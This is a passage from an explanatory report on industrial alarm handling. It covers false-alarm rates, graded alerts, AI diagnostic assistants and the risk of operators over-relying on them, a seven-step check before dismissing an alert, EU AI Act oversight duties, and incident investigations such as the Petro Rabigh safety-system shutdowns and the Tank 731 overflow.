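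However, an operator who compares each reading with its limit will find nothing wrong. The cause could be the bearing, a temperature probe that reads high or a speed sensor that reads low, and the alert does not show which. More sensors make the search harder. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) describes a system for a hydraulic press that uses 14 variables, including oil temperature, vibration and motor current. The 14 variables form 91 pairs.

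The detector's error rate can also change while the software stays the same, because what is normal for a plant depends on the weather, the raw material and equipment wear. Apak's system had one month of training data, which cannot cover a year of such changes. Engineers can retrain a detector on recent records, but if a bearing has been wearing slowly, the retrained detector may classify the worn state as normal.

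Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, review a test of models that predict conditions in tanks of antibody-producing cells. To see how the models perform outside the conditions they were built on, researchers trained them on low-yield runs and tested them on high-yield runs. Prediction error grew by 50% to 80% for models based only on data, and by 5% to 10% for a hybrid model that also included material balance equations.

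A detector that compares readings with predictions would have the same weakness as these models, which were not alarm detectors. If an alert sounds when a reading exceeds its prediction by three standard deviations of the usual error, independent hourly readings produce about 12 false alarms a year. That number rises to about 28 if the error grows by 10%, and to about 200 if it grows by half.

### Can a stricter alarm solve the problem?

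Engineers can also reduce false alarms without a better detector by raising the alarm threshold. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) tested this with 60 students in the simulated chemical plant from Manzey's earlier experiments. Participants could not check alarms, and 30 of every 100 containers were faulty.

One group had a sensitive alarm, whose alerts were correct 43% of the time, and another had a strict alarm, whose alerts were correct 69% of the time. The alarms distinguished faulty containers from good ones equally well and differed only in their alert threshold. Participants with the strict alarm followed every alert and let fewer faulty containers through than any other group. This was surprising, because the alarms' settings imply that the strict one missed about eight of the 30 faulty containers, while the sensitive one missed about one. Participants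 with the sensitive alarm missed more faulty containers by ignoring correct alerts than the strict alarm failed to detect.

The strict alarm worked well because faults were common. In the pump example, only 1 shift in 1,000 is dangerous. If the detector's scores for safe and dangerous shifts follow bell curves of equal width, a limit strict enough to make 69% of alerts true would catch only about 39% of dangerous shifts. An operator who obeyed every alert would still miss the rest. To keep catching 95% of dangerous shifts with 69% of alerts true, engineers would need a detector that gives false alarms in about 0.04% of safe shifts instead of 5%.

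Zirk and colleagues doubt that many developers will design an alarm that misses events if they could be held responsible for the consequences. Their experiment used simulated alarms with fixed error rates that participants learned beforehand, so it could not show how operators respond to a trained detector whose error rate drifts.

### Alerts that state how likely they are to be true

Graded alerts show operators how strong the evidence is. The pump's independent vibration sensor makes this simple, because a temperature alert is far more likely to be true when vibration is also abnormal. If the software showed alerts with abnormal vibration in red and the rest in amber, operators would see a red alert about once in 300 shifts. Without grading, they see an alert about once in 20 shifts, and all alerts look the same.

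Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested graded alerts with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant. Each system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43% of them were true. Half the participants saw every alert as a red alarm. For the others, a second limit divided the alerts into 16 red alarms (88% true) and 52 amber warnings (29% true).

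When people could not check, they acted on about 70% of the ungraded alarms. With graded alerts, they acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions overall.

Half the participants with each system could click a button to see data that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. They made far fewer mistakes than participants without the button. Grading no longer improved their accuracy, but it saved them effort. People with ungraded alarms checked 92% of them, while people with graded alerts checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and completed more of the arithmetic.

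Fewer wrong decisions can mean fewer needless repairs or fewer missed faults, which have very different consequences in a plant. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk counted the two separately in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, an experiment with 44 students who could not check the alerts. The table shows how many alerts they acted on per 100 containers. The last two columns are estimates from those responses and assume that participants could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same grade.

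| Alert system | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs | Faulty containers let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungraded | 38 of 68 | 22 | 14 |
| Two grades | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 11 | 13 |
| Three grades | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 10 |

Both graded systems significantly reduced needless repairs, but the differences in missed faults were not statistically significant. Grading moved the cry-wolf effect to the weaker warnings. Participants ignored nearly all the yellow warnings in the three-grade system, although 18% of them were true.

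Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that these participants had treated yellow like the green "all clear". If so, they were in effect using a strict ungraded alarm, and the extra grades might have added nothing. Zirk and colleagues therefore included the strict alarm in their later experiment, where it outperformed both graded systems. The system with three grades was better than the sensitive ungraded alarm, but the system with two grades was not significantly better. Grading still has some support, then, where designers cannot accept a strict limit.

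Giving an alert a low grade is riskier when a missed danger would do far more harm than a needless stop, because stopping can then be the right choice even if the alert is probably false. An amber label reading "probably false" would be accurate, but it would make the operator more likely to carry on.

One solution is to build the costs of errors into the display. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes that computer security software recommend investigations using the same cost rule as for stopping the pump. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the software should recommend investigating when the probability of an attack is above about 9%. Losses fell sharply in the paper's simulation, but no people took part. The simulation assumed that analysts who see raw confidence scores investigate only when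 the score is at least 70%, and this assumption by itself produces many missed attacks.

Their method also uses past outcomes to correct the scores, so that about 30% of the alerts scored at 30% turn out to be true. This is harder in a plant, where true alerts are so rare that engineers would need records from many similar pumps to check the scores.

### Assistants that diagnose a fault and suggest a response

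An explanation can give the operator something to check, such as which readings disagree. A diagnosis names a cause, and a recommendation adds what to do about it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested an AI assistant that gave both diagnoses and recommendations in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87.

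One group of participants had no special support, and a second had alarm rationalisation, which filtered out less critical alarms. A third had this filtering and on-screen procedures instead of paper ones, and the fourth had all of this plus the assistant. The assistant detected a fault early, warned of its consequences and listed recovery steps that were suited to the current situation and fewer than in the standard procedure.

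Each participant dealt with three faults. In the simplest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. In the next, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup. The hardest was a cooling fault with an alarm flood, in which the participant had 18 minutes of keeping the reactor from overheating.

The last two groups differed only in whether they had the assistant, so comparing them shows its effect most clearly. In the two tank faults, people with the assistant reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms. In the loss of nitrogen, they also adjusted the pump more accurately and had less serious consequences. In the alarm flood, they acknowledged more alarms, but no other measure differed significantly.

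Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success in the flood with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression.

| Support in the alarm flood | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
| Rationalised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Rationalised alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, plus the AI assistant | 31% | 45% |

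One model ranks the group that had the assistant third and the other ranks it first, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the assistant helped in the flood. Both models rank the group without support last. In the direct comparison, people with rationalised alarms also made significantly fewer errors than people without them.

A diagnosis was of limited use partly because only a field worker could repair the cooling fault, and the control room had to keep the reactor stable until then. An assistant might help more in an alarm flood where a control-room operator could fix the cause.

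The assistant may also have reduced people's understanding of the plant. An earlier analysis from the same project compared 48 people with and without it. Those with it were less frustrated but scored worse on questions about the state of the plant during the task. The researchers suggest that people with the assistant relied on it too heavily, while those who followed the ordinary procedures took longer but learned more about the situation.

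### Can software predict that an operator will fail?

Amazu and colleagues also investigated whether they could tell from a control system's ordinary records that an operator was in trouble. Their Bayesian network used the number of alarms, the displays the operator opened, the alarms they acknowledged and their response time. It correctly predicted success or failure in 89.5% of test cases.

For comparison, always predicting success would have been right 72% of the time, because 59 of the 82 attempts in a typical test set succeeded. The model identified about 18 of the 23 failures and wrongly predicted failure for three or four of the successful attempts.

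The strongest predictors were the number of alarms and which of the three faults the participant faced. The researchers counted alarms over the whole attempt, so the result does not show that software could predict a failure early enough for someone to help. They list their use of static models as a limitation. In a real plant, software would also have to work out which fault had occurred.

Neither model predicted failure better using how soon participants first took manual control. A trial that measures only how fast people react with an assistant could therefore misrepresent its value.

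### Explanations on a production line

Apak's study involved working operators, but only three. Each dealt with four faults from the hydraulic press on a simulated control panel. They saw only warnings and error codes on one version of the panel, and on the other they also saw the causes, an indication of confidence and a recommended action.

Apak measured response time, accuracy, workload and trust but reports no scores. Apak writes that operators put more effort into interpreting the bare warnings and that their trust in these warnings varied more. The paper also describes operators as sceptical of warnings that seemed correct but did not fit the line's routine. A table rates workload and awareness as high, medium or low, but these ratings are a conceptual comparison, not measurements.

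According to the study's abstract, as automation increases, workload falls and people become worse at responding to unusual situations. The study had only three operators, too few to establish either effect. Apak calls it exploratory and recommends larger trials. The observation about routine is still useful because it suggests that an explanation has to fit the job as well as the machine.

### Language-model assistants

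Language models can summarise alarms and suggest responses in ordinary language, but there is little evidence about how they affect plant operators. *ADMITBench* (2026) compares a model's advice with rules that engineers have encoded for a simulated reactor and a distillation column. This test can catch advice that breaks a safety limit, but it can misjudge advice when the rules are incomplete. It does not measure whether the advice is usable in a real control room, or effects on operators such as alarm fatigue.

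*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for control-room staff who run a physics instrument at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. During initial testing, the assistant will only give advice, not control the equipment. The team planned to measure the accuracy and speed of its answers, and the workload and trust of the staff who use it, but had not yet run these tests when the proposal appeared.

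Companies that sell assistants can report how many alerts their software removes or how quickly it writes a summary, but these figures do not show whether operators catch more true alarms.

Computer security research also has little evidence from real workplaces. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies of AI that filters, ranks, groups or explains security alerts. Only a small share had evidence from working security centres, and most relied on public datasets, simulations or limited data. Ndichu and colleagues classify vendor evidence separately from peer-reviewed tests with analysts. For tools based on language models, they recommend measuring how often the tool invents information, how much it changes investigation time, and how much workload it causes.

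They also cite measurements from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Software that labelled every alert harmless would be right about 99.99% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of an assistant that sorts such alerts.

### When the explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation is most dangerous when it makes a true alert seem harmless, for example by calling it a "sensor fault". Suppose that an assistant labels 95% of the pump's false temperature alerts as sensor faults, but also 10% of the true ones. Over 100,000 shifts, it would use the label about 4,755 times and be wrong nine or ten times. The label would be right 99.8% of the time, but one in ten of the real dangers that the detector caught would look harmless.

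Operators would be unlikely to discover this from experience. With two shifts a day, a wrong "sensor fault" label would appear about once in 14 years. If four crews shared the shifts, each operator would see one about once in 58 years. After years of correct labels, operators could reasonably stop checking them, and a wrong label would look like all the others.

The graded-alert experiment shows that people can rely on a label instead of checking the data. Participants who could check acted on 63% of red alarms without doing so, but on only 1% of ungraded alarms. They still checked nearly all the amber warnings, so a low grade did not make them dismiss alerts without looking. But their checks took a few seconds and gave a definite answer. Checks in a plant are often slower and less conclusive, which makes it more tempting to accept the label.

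A detailed explanation can still mislead operators. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite earlier research in which explanations led people to trust a model too much even when its predictions were unreliable. An explanation may also rest on the same readings as the alert. If an assistant infers a sensor fault from the suspect probe's own data, its explanation adds much less evidence than the independent vibration sensor would. The Enbridge analyst made a similar mistake when he used the leak software's own output to argue that its alarms were false.

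When the main nitrogen supply failed, the formaldehyde plant's assistant first diagnosed a faulty control valve, because both faults reduce the flow of nitrogen. It checked again after ten seconds, found that the flow was still too low, and corrected the diagnosis. But if an operator accepts a wrong "sensor fault" label and leaves the pump running, there may be no sign that the label is wrong until the bearing fails.

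Even when a "sensor fault" label is correct, the operator still has no temperature reading. The message "probe may be faulty, bearing temperature unknown" would make that clear, while "sensor fault" alone could lead the operator to think the alert has been dealt with. To test whether better wording helps, researchers would have to deliberately include some wrong labels and count how many the operators catch. Comparing people with and without an assistant that is usually right cannot answer that question.

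## What should operators do before they dismiss an alert?

A diagnosis of "sensor fault" is a guess until someone has checked it, whether it comes from software, a colleague or the operator's own experience. Before dismissing an alert that could mean serious harm, an operator should treat it as real and look for independent evidence. If nobody has explained the alert within a fixed time, the operator should put the equipment in a safe state. Nuclear and process-safety organisations recommend most of these steps, based mainly on accidents and expert judgement.

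### A seven-step check

1. Treat the reading as true. Ask what harm would follow if it were, and take any cheap precaution at once, such as slowing the machine. The engineer Udy describes a Californian refinery in the 1990s where a reactor temperature went off the top of its scale. The operator hesitated to believe it and did not release the pressure. The explosion and fire killed one person and injured 46.
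2. Compare it with an independent measurement. Two probes on one transmitter can share a fault, so use an instrument with its own sensor and wiring. If the two disagree, act on the more worrying one until a third measurement settles the matter. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control*, operators at a nuclear plant in November 2012 had two water-level readings about a foot apart. They assumed that the instrument with the low reading had failed, but five weeks later workers found that the other one had.
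3. Ask what else you would see if the reading were true. A real leak, for example, keeps oil missing after the flow has steadied.
4. Send someone to look, or use a camera. AIChE suggests reading a gauge on the equipment itself, looking through a sight glass or taking a sample. Ask beforehand whether the person could detect the problem if it were there, which the boat crew off Huntington Beach could hardly do in the dark.
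5. Set a time limit when the alert arrives. The clock keeps running if the alarm clears or someone suggests a new explanation, because neither shows that the danger has gone.
6. Move to a safe state if the alert is still unexplained when time runs out. An explanation counts only if some evidence for it comes from outside the suspect instrument.
7. Record who dismissed the alert and on what evidence. Writing down the evidence exposes an explanation that rests only on habit, and it gives the next shift the readings as well as the conclusion.

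Checking an alert when it first sounds can save a day or more. Chemical Processing's *Delve Deeper Into Level Overflow Incidents* describes a plant where a piping change sent product to the wrong tank. A high-level alarm sounded on that tank, and a more severe one followed the next day. Staff thought the alarms were irrelevant because they believed the product was going elsewhere. Production continued until the tank overflowed, and more than 1,000 gallons spilled before staff contained it.

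Operators cannot do the full check during an alarm flood. In that case, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, recommends that they first stabilise the plant, then analyse the alarms in detail and pick out any that do not fit the known problem.

### An example from a driverless truck

In this invented example, a driverless haul truck is travelling along a level road when an alert reports that its left rear wheel bearing is at 96 °C, above the limit of 85 °C. The mine's engineers have estimated that a failing bearing could seize 30 minutes after it passes the limit. The truck needs up to 8 minutes to reach a level parking bay at reduced speed, and the mine keeps 7 minutes in reserve. The time left for checking is

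30 − 8 − 7 = 15 minutes

| Time | What the controller does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Announces the alert and starts the 15-minute clock | |
| 14:01 | Halves the truck's speed and cancels its next trip down a ramp | The truck is safer if the reading is true |
| 14:02 | Sends a technician with a thermal camera to the parking bay, 18 minutes away | |
| 14:04 | Checks the right rear bearing, which reads 61 °C | Hot weather or a heavy load would probably have warmed both sides |
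| 14:05 | Checks a second probe in the left wheel, which reads 95 °C | Little, because both probes use the same transmitter |
| 14:07 | Looks at the last hour's readings, which climbed steadily for 25 minutes | Real heating is gradual, whereas a broken wire usually causes a jump |
| 14:10 | Shows the readings to the shift engineer without suggesting a cause | The engineer cannot explain them either |
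| 14:15 | Sends the truck to the bay because time has run out | |
| 14:23 | Puts the parked truck in suspended mode | It will not restart by itself |
| 14:25 | Has the technician confirm the mode from the truck's lights, then film both wheels from a safe distance | The left hub is 30 °C hotter than the right, so the alert was true |

The technician stays back because a hot wheel can burst a tyre. If the mine can spare the truck, the controller can also park it at 14:01 and do the remaining checks afterwards.

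If the camera had shown two equally warm hubs, the probe or its transmitter would have been faulty, and the mine would have had no warning system for that bearing. The truck would have stayed parked until the technician repaired the instrument. The log entry could read: "Alert dismissed at 15:30 by the controller and the shift engineer. Thermal camera showed both hubs equally warm. Technician replaced the transmitter. New reading 62 °C."

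### Where the rule to believe instruments comes from

AIChE's advice to believe instruments has close equivalents in the nuclear industry. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Shift Routines and Operating Practices* (1998) advises staff at its facilities to treat instruments as accurate unless someone proves them wrong, because people who ignore a reading they believe is faulty can miss abnormal conditions. The guide explains a 1990 order on running the department's facilities. The department replaced that order with *Conduct of Operations* (2010), which starts from the assumption that people make mistakes.

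Under the IAEA's 2022 safety guide for nuclear power plants, operators should treat every alarm as valid unless "other plant indications" prove otherwise. They therefore should not dismiss an alarm just because it has been false before, which is the most common reason for dismissals.

Neither organisation's paragraph on this rule mentions the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, where the operators did believe an instrument. According to Adams (2014), in *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle*, the reactor's pressure was low, but the gauge on the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, showed that the tank was full. The operators had no other direct indication of the water level. They followed their training for that combination of readings and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

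At Three Mile Island, a stuck relief valve was letting coolant escape. In *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014), the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio recalls an event there in September 1977 that began almost identically, with a relief valve that stayed open. The lesson of Three Mile Island is therefore that operators should believe their readings and also ask whether one explanation fits them all. For remote commands, for example, the IAEA recommends that an operator who closes a valve to stop a flow check that the flow has stopped, not just that the valve shows as closed.

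A case in Chemical Processing also shows the danger of believing one alarm without checking it. At a Canadian plant one January, a valve froze shut and the controls for a water tank gave a false high-level alarm. The operator lowered the target level from 80% to 75%. A few minutes later, a separate instrument raised a low-level alarm, but the operator misread it as another high-level alarm and lowered the target to 70%. Eight hours later, the tank ran out and the plant lost its steam.

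### How much evidence supports the steps

The evidence for checking is the strongest because it comes from the experiments in the simulated chemical plant, but checks there were quicker and more conclusive than many are in a real plant.

The evidence for sending someone to look comes from accidents and is mixed. At Huntington Beach, the daylight search found the oil, but the earlier searches had only strengthened a wrong explanation. A poor search can be worse than none if staff treat its result as proof.

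The advice to treat the reading as true is based on expert judgement and accident reports, which rarely include cases where operators were right to dismiss an alert. Keeping a written record also lacks experimental support, but it takes little effort. The IAEA sensibly says that operators should log as much as they can during an abnormal event but put controlling the plant first.

Johnsen and Park (2025) observe in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people can need 10 minutes to notice a crisis, understand it and act correctly. They drew on accident cases, published research and discussions with experts, so the figure is a rough guide. If harm could follow within 10 minutes of an alert, the operator should make the equipment safe before diagnosing the problem, or engineers should automate the stop.

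### What makes a time limit hold under pressure

A time limit by itself is weak. Enbridge had a 10-minute rule, and its operators broke it. Four arrangements should make the limit easier to keep, although the support for them is mostly expert opinion.

The operator needs authority to stop the machine without asking. The Department of Energy advises that staff should normally get approval for unusual operations, but in an emergency they must act and inform supervisors afterwards. An unexplained alert rarely looks like an emergency, so a company can tie this authority to a time limit. When the 15 minutes are over, the operator stops the machine without having to decide whether the situation is serious. Authority alone is not enough, since the controllers at Marshall had it and still pumped oil into a broken pipe.

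Operators also need to know that nobody will punish them for an unneeded stop. EU aviation law protects staff from punishment for decisions in line with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. Johnsen and Park credit this "just culture" with part of aviation's safety record. Airlines differ from other industries in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much just culture contributes. Enbridge also did not punish controllers for stopping a line. Even with a written policy, a manager's visible annoyance may discourage the next stop.

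A second person who did not take part in the first diagnosis can look at the evidence afresh. The IAEA recommends that nuclear plants have a safety engineer or technical adviser on duty to oversee safety independently and check whether the plant is responding as its safety analysis predicts. The Department of Energy says such advisers should not operate the equipment. Enbridge's night analyst lost this independence by naming the cause and proposing the restart. The second person should therefore see the readings before hearing anyone's theory, as the shift engineer does in the truck example. They also need the power to keep the machine stopped, because at Marshall the morning controller's doubts had no effect.

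Finally, operators need practice, because they see few real cases when the detector is good and the plant is reliable. Johnsen and Park cite Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators need more training for rare interventions as automation increases. Chemical Processing recommends practising recognising cues and anticipating what comes next. A simulator should include true alerts that resemble a familiar sensor fault, along with some false ones. If every simulated alert is true, trainees learn only to press the stop button. The case for this training is reasonable, but accidents at companies that lacked it don't show how many accidents it would have prevented.

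Operators should also limit restarts. The Department of Energy suggests that if a protective device, such as a circuit breaker, trips a second time for no apparent reason, nobody should reset it until someone has found and corrected the cause. Applying the same principle to leak alarms at Huntington Beach would have prevented six of the seven restarts.

### Objections

Stops are expensive. Control Global's *Have today's highly reliable instruments led to blind trust?* (2022) describes a crew who saw a rising pressure drop across a reactor containing a costly catalyst. They adjusted the plant and cut production when the business badly needed the product, but the reading was wrong.

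The cost threshold determines whether such a stop is worthwhile, and checking alerts first reduces the number of stops needed. In the pump example, if checks correctly explained nine out of ten false alerts within the time limit, the 37 stops a year would fall to about four. Nine out of ten is an assumption, and a plant with no independent instruments would do much worse.

Stopping and restarting can also be dangerous. Accidents are more common during start-ups, and a driverless truck parked on a blind bend or a wet ramp is a new hazard. A complete stop is therefore not always the safe state. For the crude unit at Toledo, the safe state could have been circulating the oil without new feed, and for the truck it is a level bay away from other vehicles. Engineers should choose the safe state for each serious alert in advance, when they have time to think through how a sudden stop would affect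 the rest of the plant.

The most serious objection is that staff may follow the procedure only on paper, as happened with Beta's shutdown rule. Official checks can miss this. Assessors using the Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2022) ask whether written policies clearly define the authority to stop work, but even where the policy is good, nobody in the control room may use that authority.

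Chemical Processing explains some violations by the "law of least effort": when a task seems too difficult, people eventually find an easier way. An operator who receives an alarm every ten minutes cannot spend 15 minutes on each, so the full check should apply only to alerts that could mean serious harm. Software can also time the check and move the machine to its safe state if two people have not entered their evidence before time runs out. The machine would then stop by default, although hurried staff could still type a meaningless reason.

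### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some AI used as a safety component. As Johnsen and Park summarise it, the design must let people monitor the system and intervene to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 also covers overriding the system's output, halting it in a safe state and staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a time limit for checking an alert.

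*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The earlier dates in the table come from the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

| Where the AI is used | When the high-risk duties apply | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, including safety components in gas and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
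| Safety components of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machinery | Not directly; equivalent machinery rules must apply by 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

Systems already on the market when the Act's high-risk duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. It must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or its failure must endanger them. Software that only assists users or improves performance does not count as having a safety function. A detector that stops a pump when it finds a leak clearly has one. An assistant that explains alerts is harder to classify, because its maker may call it user assistance even though a wrong "sensor fault" label could lead an operator to ignore a real danger.

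Driverless mining trucks come under the machinery rules. The European Commission must add the AI Act's design requirements to those rules, including human oversight, but it does not have to add Article 26, which covers the duties of companies that use AI systems. Manufacturers will therefore have to make it possible for a controller to intervene, but the new rules need not require the mine to give that controller the authority to do so.

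## How should alerts be reviewed afterwards?

In June 2017, a safety controller, the computer that carries out automatic shutdowns, stopped part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Engineers found nothing wrong with the plant, concluded that the controller had malfunctioned, and restarted after about a week. On 4 August six controllers tripped, and investigators looked further and found that intruders had put malware on the safety system.

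The June trip was a false alarm about the process, which was not in danger, but it correctly indicated that something was wrong with the equipment protecting the process. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the intruders meant to stop the safety system from working, and that their malware caused a fault which set off both shutdowns. No court had tested these allegations when the department published them. Julian Gutmanis, who helped to investigate the August shutdown, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

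### What the June investigation left out

Gutmanis said in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that the June inquiry covered mechanics and engineering but not computer security. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), he said that the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, collected data from the controller and blamed a mechanical failure. Schneider replied that the plant's staff had removed the main processors and sent them to its laboratory in California, which tested them, found no faulty component and sent them back.

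A malfunction was a reasonable first guess, since controllers break down far more often than intruders attack them. But if Schneider's account is right, the clean test should have made the engineers less sure of it. Suppose they were 95% sure of a hardware failure, and that a laboratory finds the fault in 80% of hardware failures. A clean result would then cut the odds of a hardware failure from 19 to 1 to 3.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 79%. Hardware would still be the most likely cause, but there would be about a one in five chance that something else had tripped the safety system.

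Schneider said it could test only whether the controllers worked correctly. A wider review would have asked why a working controller had shut down the plant:

- Which part failed? If tests find none, the cause is still unknown.
- Who had connected to the controller, or to the workstation that engineers use to program it, since it last behaved normally?
- Had other systems recorded anything odd? The plant's antivirus software had flagged a hacking tool, and investigators later found remote connections from the office network to engineering workstations.
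- What evidence could the investigation destroy? According to Schneider, cutting the power to the processors had erased their memory.
- Who else should look at the evidence? Engineers usually look after safety controllers, and security staff may never hear that one has tripped.

Staff could probably have found some of the answers in June. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders had reached a safety-system workstation by late May. The laboratory lists 41 traces that the attack left before the August shutdown and judges that staff were more likely to have noticed 14 of them. It estimates that with earlier notice, staff could have understood the attack in less than ten days, but its analysts made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for.

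The missed opportunity was expensive, although the exact cost is uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the ten-day outage in August lost the company about $938,000 in revenue. That seems too low for a full shutdown of the complex, because E&E News reports that the company sells more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $25 million a day.

*Operational Process for Trigger Identification and Comprehension (OPTIC)* (Honas, 2024) describes a free application that guides plant staff through deciding whether an anomaly is a maintenance problem or a possible attack.

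A plant can review its alerts by investigating incidents, checking its alarm records regularly, and auditing a sample of the alerts that operators dismissed. Petro Rabigh investigated its incident but stopped at the first plausible cause.

### Why a dismissal made sense at the time

Incident investigations often stop at "operator error". In August 2008, Tank 731 at a refinery overflowed with sulphuric acid that contained dissolved sulphur dioxide. The gas escaped and caused burning in the eyes, noses, throats and lungs of workers, several of whom were more than 100 yards away. The board operator had silenced a high-level alarm 13 minutes before the overflow.

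*STAMP-Based Analysis of SBS Tank 731 Overflow Accident*, by Leveson, Stringfellow and Thomas, re-examines the official investigation. Their method, STAMP, treats an accident as a failure of control at several levels, from the equipment up to company management. For each person, the analyst sets out their responsibilities, their actions, and what they believed about the plant at the time. A table compares the tank's actual state with the information the board operator had.

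| Time | Tank | What the board operator saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 08:33 | Level 7.2 feet | Opened a valve to send acid to the tank, but the flow meter, which was broken, showed no flow |
| 09:25 | 7.7 feet and rising | Still saw no flow, heard nothing from a broken alarm at 7.5 feet, and sent the valve a command to close |
| 09:37 | 8.5 feet | Acknowledged a high-level alarm, then disabled it about 90 seconds later |
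| 09:50 | Overflowing | Was dealing with an alarm from another unit |
| 10:00 | Gas escaping | Received a gas alarm and another alarm from the other unit at about the same time |

The official report stated that the evidence "should have been sufficient" for the operator to realise that the tank was filling. Leveson and colleagues point out that most of the evidence suggested that it was not. The meter showed no flow, the operator had sent the command to close the valve, and the lower alarm had not sounded. Nobody had told the operator that the meter and the lower alarm were faulty, and the valve had no sensor to confirm that it had closed. The operator concluded that liquid was "tickling" the level sensor.

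This defence goes a little too far. The operator could have called up a graph of the tank's level. Leveson and colleagues see little reason to have done so before the overflow, but an alarm that contradicts everything else is a good reason. The level had risen 0.8 feet in the previous 12 minutes, so if the working transmitter was recording it, the graph would have shown the tank filling after the valve had supposedly closed. Investigators can conclude that the operator should have checked and still ask why checking was not routine.

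The two analyses led to different remedies:

| Problem | Official report | Leveson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The operator dismissed the level alarm | Reinforce the duty to respond to alarms, and give each level sensor two alarm points | Find out why false alarms are frequent, and add an alarm for a level that rises while the valve should be closed |
| Instruments were faulty | No recommendation | Mark faulty instruments clearly for operators, remove barriers to reporting faults, and complete critical repairs on time |
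| The evacuation alarm sounded 54 minutes after the gas alarm | Consider a higher gas alarm that triggers immediate evacuation, and stress that employees should assess the situation | Specify when to evacuate, make someone responsible for sounding the alarm, and make the gas alarm audible |

The middle row shows the clearest benefit of the wider analysis, because it covers maintenance problems that reminding operators to respond to alarms would not have fixed. The faulty level transmitter had been erratic since January 2006, but nobody wrote a repair order until July 2008. Technicians supposedly fixed it on 25 July, but two weeks later it was not working properly. Safety repair orders at the refinery were 86 days old on average, against a target of 28.

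The official report made eight recommendations and Leveson and colleagues made 25. The longer list is not necessarily better, since a refinery may struggle to carry out 25 changes, and some are requests for further investigation, such as finding out why a drain was blocked. Leveson and colleagues had only the official report and answers to a few questions, so they could not establish why managers had allowed the repairs to be delayed. Their comparison shows that the method finds more causes, but does not show whether it prevents more accidents.

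*Investigating Beyond the Human Machinery* (Mackenzie and Holmstrom, 2008) describes a refinery explosion in Gallup, New Mexico, that seriously injured four workers as they removed a faulty pump. Staff had submitted 23 repair orders for that pump in the previous year, but nobody had analysed why it kept failing. The French Ministry of Ecology studied 325 accidents involving automated control and found that mistakes by control room operators outnumbered hardware and software failures. It traced those mistakes mainly to organisational causes.

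### Which records an investigation needs

To find out why an operator dismissed an alarm, an investigator needs the alarm's history as well as the events of the day. Chemical Processing suggests collecting how often the alarm sounds, how often operators shelve it, any changes to its limit, and any periods when staff took it out of service. The investigator can then ask whether the operator received no alarm, received one and did nothing, or took the wrong action, since each failure needs a different remedy. An alarm that sounds ten times a day is probably a nuisance, but if it had never sounded before, the operator may not have known what it meant.

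The same article warns against the common recommendations to add a second alarm, repeat the first one, raise its priority, or make it flash. Operators who know that a second alarm will follow may stop acting on the first. After the Canadian operator misread a low-level alarm as a high-level one, the company added another low-level alarm, although a clearer display would have addressed the problem more directly.

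The Tank 731 investigators also proposed extra alarm points. A higher alarm can give an operator another chance to notice an overflow, but this operator had ignored the first alarm because it seemed false, and a second one from the same sensor might have seemed false too.

### Reviewing alarm records every month

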